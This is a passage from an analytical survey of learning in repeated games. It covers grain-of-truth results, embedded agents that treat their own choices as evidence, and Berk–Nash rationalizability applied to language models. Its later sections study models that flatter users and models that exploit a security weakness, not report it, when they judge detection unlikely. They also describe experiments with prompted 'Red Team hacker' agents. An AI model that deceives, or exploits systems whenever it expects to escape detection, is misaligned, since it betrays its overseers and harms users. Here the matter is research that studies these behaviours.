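The result above depends on the choice of the two strategies. Suppose instead that each player gives a probability of 80 per cent to "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, and 20 per cent to "always cooperate". Cooperating forever earns 20 against either. But a player can test the other by defecting once and then cooperating once. If the other retaliates, the player goes back to cooperating and earns 19.2 in total. If the other doesn't, the player defects from then on and earns 29.1. The test earns 21.2 on average, so both players defect in the first round. Each had given the other's defection a probability of zero, so neither can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs after seeing it.

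Adding the test to each player's list of strategies doesn't solve the problem in general. The new list changes what each player expects and therefore its best response, which may again be missing from the other player's list. A longer list can even make the problem worse. If each player considers every strategy that depends on at most the last three rounds, then to respond best it has to work out which of these the other is using, and this usually requires remembering more than three rounds.

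Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that the problem arises in many infinitely repeated games. In these games, if beliefs satisfy a diversity condition he calls neutrality, each player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not occur. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result. Suppose players learn to forecast play whenever each uses a strategy the other anticipates, and the sets of anticipated strategies are rich enough. Then, for a large class of games, neither player anticipates any of the other's best responses.

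These results are consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but they suggest that its condition is more demanding than it seems. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), who give a different proof that beliefs converge, point out that absolute continuity requires the players to agree from the start on which events are possible, and they doubt the theorem's relevance for this reason. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, is more optimistic. He shows that for play to converge to Nash equilibrium, players need only be able to learn optimal strategies, and that beliefs can meet this weaker requirement in an important class of games, including coordination games such as the assurance game.

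### An oracle for programs that use it

To avoid the circle, a set of strategies must contain the best responses of players who hold beliefs over that same set. Finding a large set of this kind is called the grain-of-truth problem. The strategies that computer programs can carry out do not form such a set, as AIXI illustrates. This idealised agent, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that a program can generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans optimally. No program can reproduce AIXI's behaviour, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains a second AIXI.

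Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses a reflective oracle, which programs can consult while they run. A query tests whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above a chosen number *p*. That program may consult the same oracle, so it could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability equals *p* exactly. If it answers this program's query with a coin toss, the program outputs 1 half the time, and either answer is acceptable. Fallenstein and others proved in 2015 that such an oracle exists.

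An agent with the oracle can predict another agent that is using the oracle to predict it. The set of environments that these programs can generate therefore contains the optimal agents for that set, which solves the grain-of-truth problem. Nachbar's theorem still holds, so although the set includes every computable environment, it cannot be rich in Nachbar's sense in the games the theorem covers.

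If the agents know the game, Kalai and Lehrer's result applies and they approach an ε-Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that, surprisingly, such players can reach equilibria that involve randomising, even though a Bayesian player does not have to randomise.

Bayesian agents that don't know the game can keep a false belief because they never test it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that agents still approach an ε-Nash equilibrium if they explore enough, for example by Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, an agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. But reaching a Nash equilibrium needn't lead to cooperation. Leike points out in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that always defecting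 is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that the outcome depends on the agents' initial beliefs and on chance.

However, no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that approaches the right answer, but it can't determine when its current estimate is close enough. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* shows that limit-computable strategies with a grain of truth exist for every computable game. They include strategies that approach an ε-Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know the game. This existence result doesn't provide an algorithm that anyone could run to play well by a deadline.

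### One's own choice as evidence

The agents discussed so far predict everyone except themselves. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study "embedded" agents, which also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis of an embedded agent is a "universe" that describes the agent's behaviour along with everything else. The agent updates its beliefs after its own actions as well as its observations. When agents resemble one another, perhaps because they are copies of the same AI model or have found similar solutions to similar problems, an agent's own action is evidence about what the others will do.

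A single round of the prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. An agent that treats the other agent's choice as fixed assigns some probability *q* to the other cooperating. Cooperating then earns 2*q* on average, and defecting earns 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, which is 1 more whatever *q* is.

An embedded agent uses two probabilities. Let $q_C$ be the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent does, and $q_D$ the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent defects. The agent cooperates if

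$$2q_C>1+2q_D,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q_C-q_D>\tfrac12.$$

Suppose the agent thinks the other is an exact copy with probability α, and otherwise an independent agent with the same prior probability *m* of cooperating. Then $q_C=\alpha+(1-\alpha)m$ and $q_D=(1-\alpha)m$, so the difference is α, which is also the correlation the agent expects between the two choices. With these payoffs, it cooperates when α is above 0.5. The table shows what it expects when *m* is one half.

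| Correlation between the choices | $q_C$ | $q_D$ | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Agents that start with a weaker belief can learn that they are alike. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that repeat the game, care only about the current round, and never randomise. They always make the same choice, and each match is evidence that they are copies. If $m_k$ is the prior probability that an independent agent defects in the first *k* rounds against a defector, then after *k* rounds of mutual defection the probability of a copy is

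$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

For example, let α be 0.1, and suppose an independent agent always defects with probability 0.02. The remaining probability halves with each round of defection, so $m_k = 0.02+0.98\times 2^{-k}$. The probability that the other agent is a copy rises from 10 per cent to 18, 30, 44 and 58 per cent. The agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. If α were 0.01, the probability would never exceed 34 per cent, and they would defect forever.

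An agent with these beliefs loses little against a player that always defects. It would cooperate in the fifth round and earn 0 instead of 1. It would then know from the mismatch that the other player isn't a copy, and would go back to defecting.

### Equilibrium for embedded agents

Meulemans and colleagues use the name subjective Nash equilibrium for Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, in which each agent best-responds to a model of its environment that assigns the true probabilities to everything the agent observes. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, agent *i* instead has a model $\rho_i$ of the whole universe, which must assign the true probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as its observations. The agent predicts the result *e* of an action *a* after history *h* with the conditional probability $\rho_i(e\mid h,a)$, and its strategy must be a best response to these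 predictions. In a repeated game with simultaneous moves, a model of the environment alone has to treat the others' current moves as independent of the agent's own, whereas $\rho_i$ can treat them as correlated.

An agent that is certain to cooperate has no conditional probability for what would happen if it defected, because calculating one would mean dividing by zero. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by starting with beliefs that give every action some small probability, then shrinking that probability towards zero. Suppose an agent gives mutual cooperation a probability of 99 per cent and mutual defection 1 per cent. It expects the other agent to defect whenever it defects itself, so it expects a payoff of 1 from defecting and prefers to cooperate. This remains true as the 1 per cent shrinks to zero, so mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

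If the agent instead believed that each player independently defects by mistake 1 per cent of the time, it would expect 2.98 from defecting and would defect. As mistakes become rarer, the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1 under both beliefs, so no record of mutual cooperation can distinguish between them.

Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium, in which all agents use the same commonly known probabilities to judge what a deviation would imply. Every embedded equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium, but the reverse isn't true. Mutual cooperation can be an embedded equilibrium, but it is never a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, because either agent could gain 1 by defecting if the other's choice stayed fixed. It is therefore only a 1-Nash equilibrium, though each agent earns twice as much as under mutual defection.

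### What the theorems assume

The main convergence theorem is close to Kalai and Lehrer's. If embedded agents have a grain of truth and never give any action a probability of zero, their play in a repeated game approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also share a model, it approaches the outcome of an embedded equilibrium. Agents whose initial beliefs treat their own strategy as independent of everyone else's behave like Kalai and Lehrer's players and approach a Nash equilibrium. Whether better prediction leads toward Nash equilibrium or away from it therefore depends on the agents' initial beliefs.

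To show that the grain of truth is achievable, Meulemans and colleagues prove that a reflective universal inductor exists. This inductor is a weighted average of the predictions of all programs of a certain kind, including programs that consult the average itself. With this inductor, unlike with a reflective oracle, programs that run forever without producing an output don't add arbitrary probabilities to the predictions. But all agents must share the same initial beliefs, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

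Agents that plan only a few steps ahead can learn to predict their own future planning and so, in effect, look further ahead. The proof that this works in the long run needs an extra condition, and Meulemans and colleagues show that the simplicity-weighted beliefs they favour do not meet it. The condition is unnecessary if the agents plan more steps ahead as time goes on.

Cooperation depends on how much weight the initial beliefs give to similarity. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simpler universes deserve more weight, and that a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that beliefs weighted by simplicity always contain some link between an agent and its environment, but cooperation in the single-round game requires a correlation above 0.5. They also prove that beliefs that allow for similarity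 predict at least as well on average as beliefs that leave it out, assuming that universes occur as often as the agent's own initial beliefs imply.

The results are weaker when agents see only part of what happens or don't know how rewards arise. An agent might wrongly believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, and never find out. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs, and the same is true of subjective Nash equilibrium. In this setting, neither concept rules out any of these strategies unless one restricts the agents' beliefs or makes them explore.

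### Is cooperation a mistake about causation?

Critics of this reasoning object that the two agents choose separately, so one agent's choice can't change the other's. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other agent does. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action causes, so it should defect even against a copy of itself. Evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues adopt, instead recommends the action with the best expected outcome when the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.

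They reply that the embedded agent has no false belief about causes. In every universe it considers, the players' current moves are independent given their strategies and the history. Its own action is only evidence about which universe it is in. For contrast, they describe an agent that assigns the same probability α to its environment copying its moves. This agent starts to cooperate at the same threshold, but it wrongly thinks that it makes the other player cooperate.

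This reply answers the charge of confusion but doesn't prove that an agent should choose by evidence. To support that claim, Meulemans and colleagues cite two philosophers, Arif Ahmed, who has described cases where causal decision theory leads to inconsistent choices over time, and Wolfgang Spohn, who allows for causal links between the agents' decision processes. Meulemans and colleagues also give the practical reason that today's AI prediction models estimate conditional probabilities, and it isn't easy to make them represent an intervention.

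Such reasoning fails for the sellers with correlated price tests, who treated a correlation as a guide to what would happen if they changed their own price and so missed the gain from undercutting their rival. Exact copies that receive the same inputs and never randomise are different, because one can't defect while the other cooperates. If the copies explored by randomising independently, they would sometimes make different choices. Once they had learned that they both do this, each could infer almost nothing about the other's move from its own, and would defect.

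## Whether wrong beliefs explain language-model failures

Language models often agree with users who are wrong (sycophancy). They also state invented facts with confidence (hallucination) and sometimes deceive people. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue that all three behaviors can be optimal for an agent whose model of the world is misspecified. On this view, a language model flatters its users because its hypotheses leave out the truth and its own data don't correct it. The seller who misjudged demand sometimes charged 10 for the same kind of reason.

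### Actions that can persist

The argument relies on a concept from *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025). A Berk–Nash equilibrium requires a single belief that fits the agent's long-run data and justifies everything the agent does. Berk–Nash rationalizability instead describes a set of actions that can support one another, even if the agent keeps switching between them.

For any set of actions *B*, let Γ(*B*) contain every action that is a best response to some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of the actions in *B*. The set is self-justifying if

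$$B\subseteq\Gamma(B),$$

and the rationalizable actions form the largest self-justifying set. To find it, one starts with all actions, keeps only those in Γ, and repeats this with the remaining actions until no more drop out.

Both of the seller's prices are rationalizable, because the data from each price make the other look better. Neither price is an equilibrium by itself. Unlike rationalizability, the equilibrium determines how often the seller charges 10.

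Esponda and Pouzo prove that any action learning agents take infinitely often is rationalizable. If only one action is rationalizable, behaviour converges to it, but if several are, the result doesn't guarantee that any particular one will last.

### How approval can confirm a wrong belief

Suppose an assistant can either agree with a user's false claim or correct it, and that it wants the user's approval. Xu and colleagues assume that it can't treat agreement and correctness as separate reasons for approval. It considers only hypotheses in which agreeing earns approval with probability θ and correcting earns it with probability 1 − θ. Let the true probabilities be $p_S$ for agreeing and $p_H$ for correcting. If the assistant agrees in a share π of cases, the best-fitting hypothesis is

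$$\theta^*=\pi p_S+(1-\pi)(1-p_H).$$

The assistant prefers to agree if θ\* is above 0.5 and to correct if it is below. The table gives worked examples for four pairs of approval rates.

| True approval: agree, correct | Expected after always agreeing | Expected after always correcting | What can persist | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30% | 60%, 40% | 70%, 30% | Agreeing | Agree |
| 30%, 80% | 30%, 70% | 20%, 80% | Correcting | Correct |
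| 60%, 80% | 60%, 40% | 20%, 80% | Either | Correct |
| 20%, 40% | 20%, 80% | 60%, 40% | Switching between them | Correct |

The third row shows how an assistant can get stuck in sycophancy. If it always agrees, it earns approval 60 per cent of the time, exactly as it expects. It infers that corrections would earn approval only 40 per cent of the time, when they would actually earn it 80 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding honesty more than sycophancy isn't enough to rule out sycophancy. In their model, corrections must earn approval more than half the time and agreement must earn it less than half the time.

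In the fourth row, whichever answer the assistant gives earns so little approval that the other looks better. Xu and colleagues say this case has no equilibrium because they count only equilibria in which the assistant always gives the same answer. If it can randomise, there is an equilibrium in which it agrees 25 per cent of the time and expects 50 per cent approval from either answer. It gets only 35 per cent, so unlike the assistant in the third row, it has evidence that its model is wrong.

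An assistant can fall into the trap in the third row without a misspecified model. Even if it estimates the two approval rates separately, it could believe that corrections earn approval 40 per cent of the time, and if it always agreed, it would never find out otherwise. Xu and colleagues compare their assistant with one that knows the two rates, so the comparison removes both the misspecification and the missing evidence.

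The misspecification matters once the assistant experiments. If it corrects users 10 per cent of the time, an assistant that keeps separate estimates will soon learn the 80 per cent approval rate. An assistant that mixes up agreement and correctness arrives at a θ\* of 0.56 and still prefers to agree. It would prefer to correct users only if it already did so more than 25 per cent of the time.

The trap also requires people to rate each answer separately, such as with a thumbs up or down, and the two approval rates must not add up to 100 per cent. In a common form of training on human feedback, a person instead compares two answers and picks the better one. The rates then add up to 100 per cent, as the assistant assumes, so its model is correct and it learns which answer people prefer.

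Xu and colleagues model hallucination with the same mathematics, replacing agreement with a fluent false answer and correction with a less fluent true one. This case therefore adds an interpretation but no independent evidence.

### Deception and the risk of being caught

In the model of deception, an agent can exploit a security weakness or report it. The reward is 100 for an undetected exploit, −100 for a detected one, and 10 for reporting. If the agent assigns probability θ to detection, its expected reward from an exploit is 100 − 200θ, so it prefers to report when θ is above 0.45.

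Suppose the true probability of getting caught is above 0.45, and the agent considers only a limited range of probabilities. If the whole range is below 0.45, the agent exploits forever, however often it gets caught, and if the whole range is above 0.45, it always reports. If the range includes values on both sides, reporting is an equilibrium, but exploiting is also rationalizable, because an agent that has never tried an exploit has no evidence against a low risk.

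Xu and colleagues call this last case "brittle alignment". But an agent that believed the risk was low would try an exploit. If it kept every result and updated its beliefs correctly, it would eventually learn that the risk was too high and stop. Exploiting is therefore rationalizable here but can't last. This is possible because the theorem holds in only one direction.

The proposed remedy is to build agents that cannot form dangerously optimistic beliefs. For example, a component that estimates risk could have a fixed lower limit on its estimates. But the right limit depends on the stakes. A limit of 50 per cent would prevent exploits at the payoffs above, but if a successful exploit had a payoff of 1,000, an agent would exploit whenever it estimated the risk at below 90 per cent.

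### Six models and two experiments

Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano in more than 30,000 trials with over 1.5 million interactions. They didn't retrain the models, so a model could learn only from the record of the last ten rounds in its prompt.

In the sycophancy experiment, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. Its instructions were to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1 and to check the record for what earned a reward. The researchers varied the approval rates for agreeing and for correcting over a ten-by-ten grid. They ran ten trials of 50 rounds for each pair of rates and measured how often the model agreed and switched answers in the final rounds.

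The results broadly matched the theory. Median agreement was near zero when only corrections were frequently approved, and agreement was nearly total in the reverse case. When both approval rates were high, results varied widely between runs, and some models got stuck agreeing. Models switched most often when both rates were low.

The second experiment used the security game, with detection probabilities from 0 to 100 per cent and prompts describing three agents. The first agent was to assume a detection risk below 10 per cent and rarely change this estimate, even after failures. The second was to assume a risk above 90 per cent. The third was to estimate the risk from its record but keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent. The first agent exploited almost every time, even when detection was certain, while the second hardly ever did, even when detection was impossible. The third exploited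 less as the risk rose but often didn't stop completely above 45 per cent.

### Do the choices reveal beliefs?

Xu and colleagues neither varied nor measured the models' beliefs in the sycophancy experiment. They assume that earlier training had taught the models to confuse satisfaction with agreement. The behaviour they found is consistent with that belief, but also with others.

For example, suppose a model estimates each answer's approval rate separately and assumes 50 per cent for any answer missing from its ten-round record. It will tend to keep giving an answer that earns more than 50 per cent approval and abandon one that earns less. It therefore gets stuck on one answer when both rates are high and keeps switching when both are low, with the same dividing lines at 50 per cent. A longer record would largely prevent the switching, which happens because the other answer's results drop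 out of the record. It wouldn't stop the model from getting stuck, because the model gathers no evidence about the answer it isn't giving.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by writing the record instead of letting the model produce it. Suppose the record shows 90 agreements, 54 of them approved, and 10 corrections, 8 of them approved. A model that keeps separate estimates should correct. A model that combines the two kinds of data as the theory assumes would estimate θ\* as 0.56 and agree. The experimenter could also ask the model to forecast approval. If the model mixes up agreement and correctness, more approval for agreement should lower its forecast for corrections, even with no new data on corrections.

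The security experiment tried to vary agents' beliefs, but its prompts also gave them different roles and priorities. The overconfident agent was told it was a "Red Team hacker", and the pessimistic one was told that safety was its highest priority. A model could follow these instructions without holding any particular belief about risk. The experiment is useful evidence that models can follow a prompt despite a record full of failures, but it is weak evidence about the beliefs they acquire in training.

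Memory could also explain some of the third agent's behaviour. Suppose detection is certain and the agent assumes the minimum detection risk of 10 per cent whenever its record contains no exploits. It exploits once, gets caught, and reports for ten rounds. The failure then drops out of its record and it tries again, which an agent with a complete record would not do. It therefore exploits in about 9 per cent of rounds.

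### Wrong beliefs or rewarded habits?

A simpler explanation for sycophancy, which requires no false belief, is that people approve of agreement more often than correction, and training strengthens whatever they approve of. Even in the model from *Epistemic Traps*, an assistant that knows how often users approve of agreement and of correction will agree with them whenever agreement gets more approval. Xu and colleagues also accept that human preference data often favour agreement.

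The two explanations predict different behaviour when corrections earn more approval than agreement but agreement still earns approval more than half the time, as in the table's third row. Suppose a developer starts with a model that agrees with users 90 per cent of the time and trains it with approval rates of 60 per cent for agreement and 80 per cent for corrections. An algorithm that directly strengthens answers with above-average rewards will gradually move the model towards correcting users. If the model instead learns the combined estimate and acts on it, it will keep agreeing. The training would have to run long enough to include many corrections, because a model that rarely tries them learns slowly under either explanation.

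Asking the trained model what users would approve of could provide further evidence. If it correctly forecasts that correcting a user would earn more approval but agrees with the user anyway, a false belief about approval can't be the whole explanation. If it forecasts that agreeing would earn more approval, and starts correcting users once it is given the true approval rates, the belief probably matters. This test assumes that the model's stated forecasts are related to its choices.

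### How well actions follow beliefs

Every equilibrium concept covered so far assumes that agents best-respond to their beliefs. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tests whether language models do this by comparing their stated beliefs with their actions at the same point in a game. The games include Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker, and Liar's Dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice.

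The rate at which a model's actions match its beliefs means little unless it is compared with chance, because a random action is often a best response. In Kuhn poker a random action is a best response 50 per cent of the time, but in Liar's Dice only 12 per cent. *Instrumenting Failure* therefore reports how far each model's rate exceeds chance, counting only settings where the model's actions responded to the state of the game.

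| Model family | Best responses to stated beliefs, compared with chance |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 19 percentage points above |
| Mistral | 17 percentage points above (four settings) |
| OLMo | 4 percentage points below |

If Qwen's average margin applied to Kuhn poker, its actions would be best responses to its stated beliefs about 69 per cent of the time. Those beliefs were only slightly more accurate than giving every possibility the same probability. Their average distance from the correct equilibrium beliefs was 0.25 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, compared with about 0.35 for equal probabilities.

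A model may hold information that it doesn't state. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such information in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained simple statistical predictors, called linear probes, to read hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's strategy or cards, from the models' internal activity. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers.

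The models would have earned more in about 95 per cent of games if they had acted optimally on what the probes found. But when Sobotka and colleagues put this information into the prompt, the models didn't consistently earn more, so a better belief wasn't enough to produce better play. The models also favoured actions labelled with certain letters, regardless of what those actions did.

In their sample prompt, action B pays at least 7.9 and action A at most 4.4, yet the record shows the player choosing A in rounds 2 and 8. If the record comes from real play, no belief about the opponent's next move could make these choices best responses.

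The 95 per cent figure doesn't prove that the models ignored their own beliefs, because a probe finds the information that best predicts the truth, and the model may not use that information when it chooses. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that what they call internal beliefs may not be beliefs in the ordinary sense. When they shifted the models' internal activity toward a particular belief, the effect on the models' actions was weak.

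*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) finds a closer connection between a model's beliefs and its failures by applying probes to its written reasoning in repeated games that resemble the prisoner's dilemma. In most games, the model was more likely to reach the best action when it had identified its opponent's strategy. Against tit for tat, the games split over time by whether the model recognised the opponent, and it did worse when it didn't.

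Recognising the opponent mattered less when defection was the best response than when cooperation was, because the model already tended to defect when uncertain. A model can therefore choose the right action without the right belief, so its choices alone are poor evidence of what it believes.

These results weaken the argument of *Epistemic Traps*, which depends on models forming beliefs from their data and then choosing the best action given those beliefs. They don't refute it, because the games differ from conversations with users and stronger models may act on their beliefs more reliably. But outside researchers can't use probes on most leading commercial models, because the developers don't give access to the models' internal activity.

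### Users who change too

*Epistemic Traps* models a single agent in a stationary environment. It represents users only as two fixed approval rates and the security team only as a fixed probability of detection. Real users notice how an assistant behaves and may change what they approve of.

Suppose agreement earns 60 per cent approval and corrections would earn 80 per cent, but the assistant always agrees because it wrongly believes corrections would earn less. If users grow tired of flattery, approval for agreement may fall to 40 per cent. The assistant will then start correcting them, and the trap disappears. If users get used to agreement instead, approval for corrections may fall to 40 per cent. The assistant's belief is then true, and agreeing is the best way to earn approval.

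The fixed model can't represent either change. It also can't show whether an assistant would benefit from influencing its users' tastes, or how the approval it receives depends on competing assistants. The deception model has a similar problem if a company detects more exploits after each attack, because the risk then depends on how often the agent exploits.

The original Berk–Nash rationalizability covers games, where beliefs must fit the outcomes of all players' combined actions. Applying it here would require a model of what users want and how they learn. Small modeling errors can matter a lot in games. Esponda and Pouzo describe a 2023 model by Takeshi Murooka and Yuichi Yamamoto in which players see a shared outcome but not each other's actions, so each infers the other's action by working out the equilibrium they think they are playing. Under some technical assumptions, even an arbitrarily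 small error in the players' model prevents their beliefs from staying close to the truth.

### Causal mirage equilibrium

Tembine (2025), in *Causal Mirage Equilibrium in Agentic Machine Intelligence*, proposes a separate equilibrium concept for hallucinations that sustain themselves. It measures "mirage intensity" as

$$M=\frac{r\,c}{g+\varepsilon},$$

where *r* is how strongly an agent's internal state reinforces itself, *c* is its confidence, *g* is how well that state matches reality, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a causal mirage equilibrium, the agents' internal states and the overall pattern of behaviour remain stable, *M* is above 1 for every agent, and each agent chooses its best action from those that keep *M* above 1. An agent that would do better by checking the facts may therefore be unable to, because the definition excludes that action. Tembine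 proves that such an equilibrium exists, but the proof assumes that every agent always has an action that keeps *M* above 1. The abstract also announces a theorem about when agents lose touch with reality, but the main text proves only existence and an equivalent description of the equilibrium. The concept doesn't yet make a testable claim, because Tembine leaves the measurement of *M* in language models to future work. Without a fixed scale for *r* and *c*, the threshold of 1 has no empirical meaning, since doubling the scale of *r* would double *M* without changing anything about the agent. To test the idea, researchers would have to fix the measurements in advance and then check whether models with *M* above 1 really do hold on to false claims for longer when they see contrary evidence.
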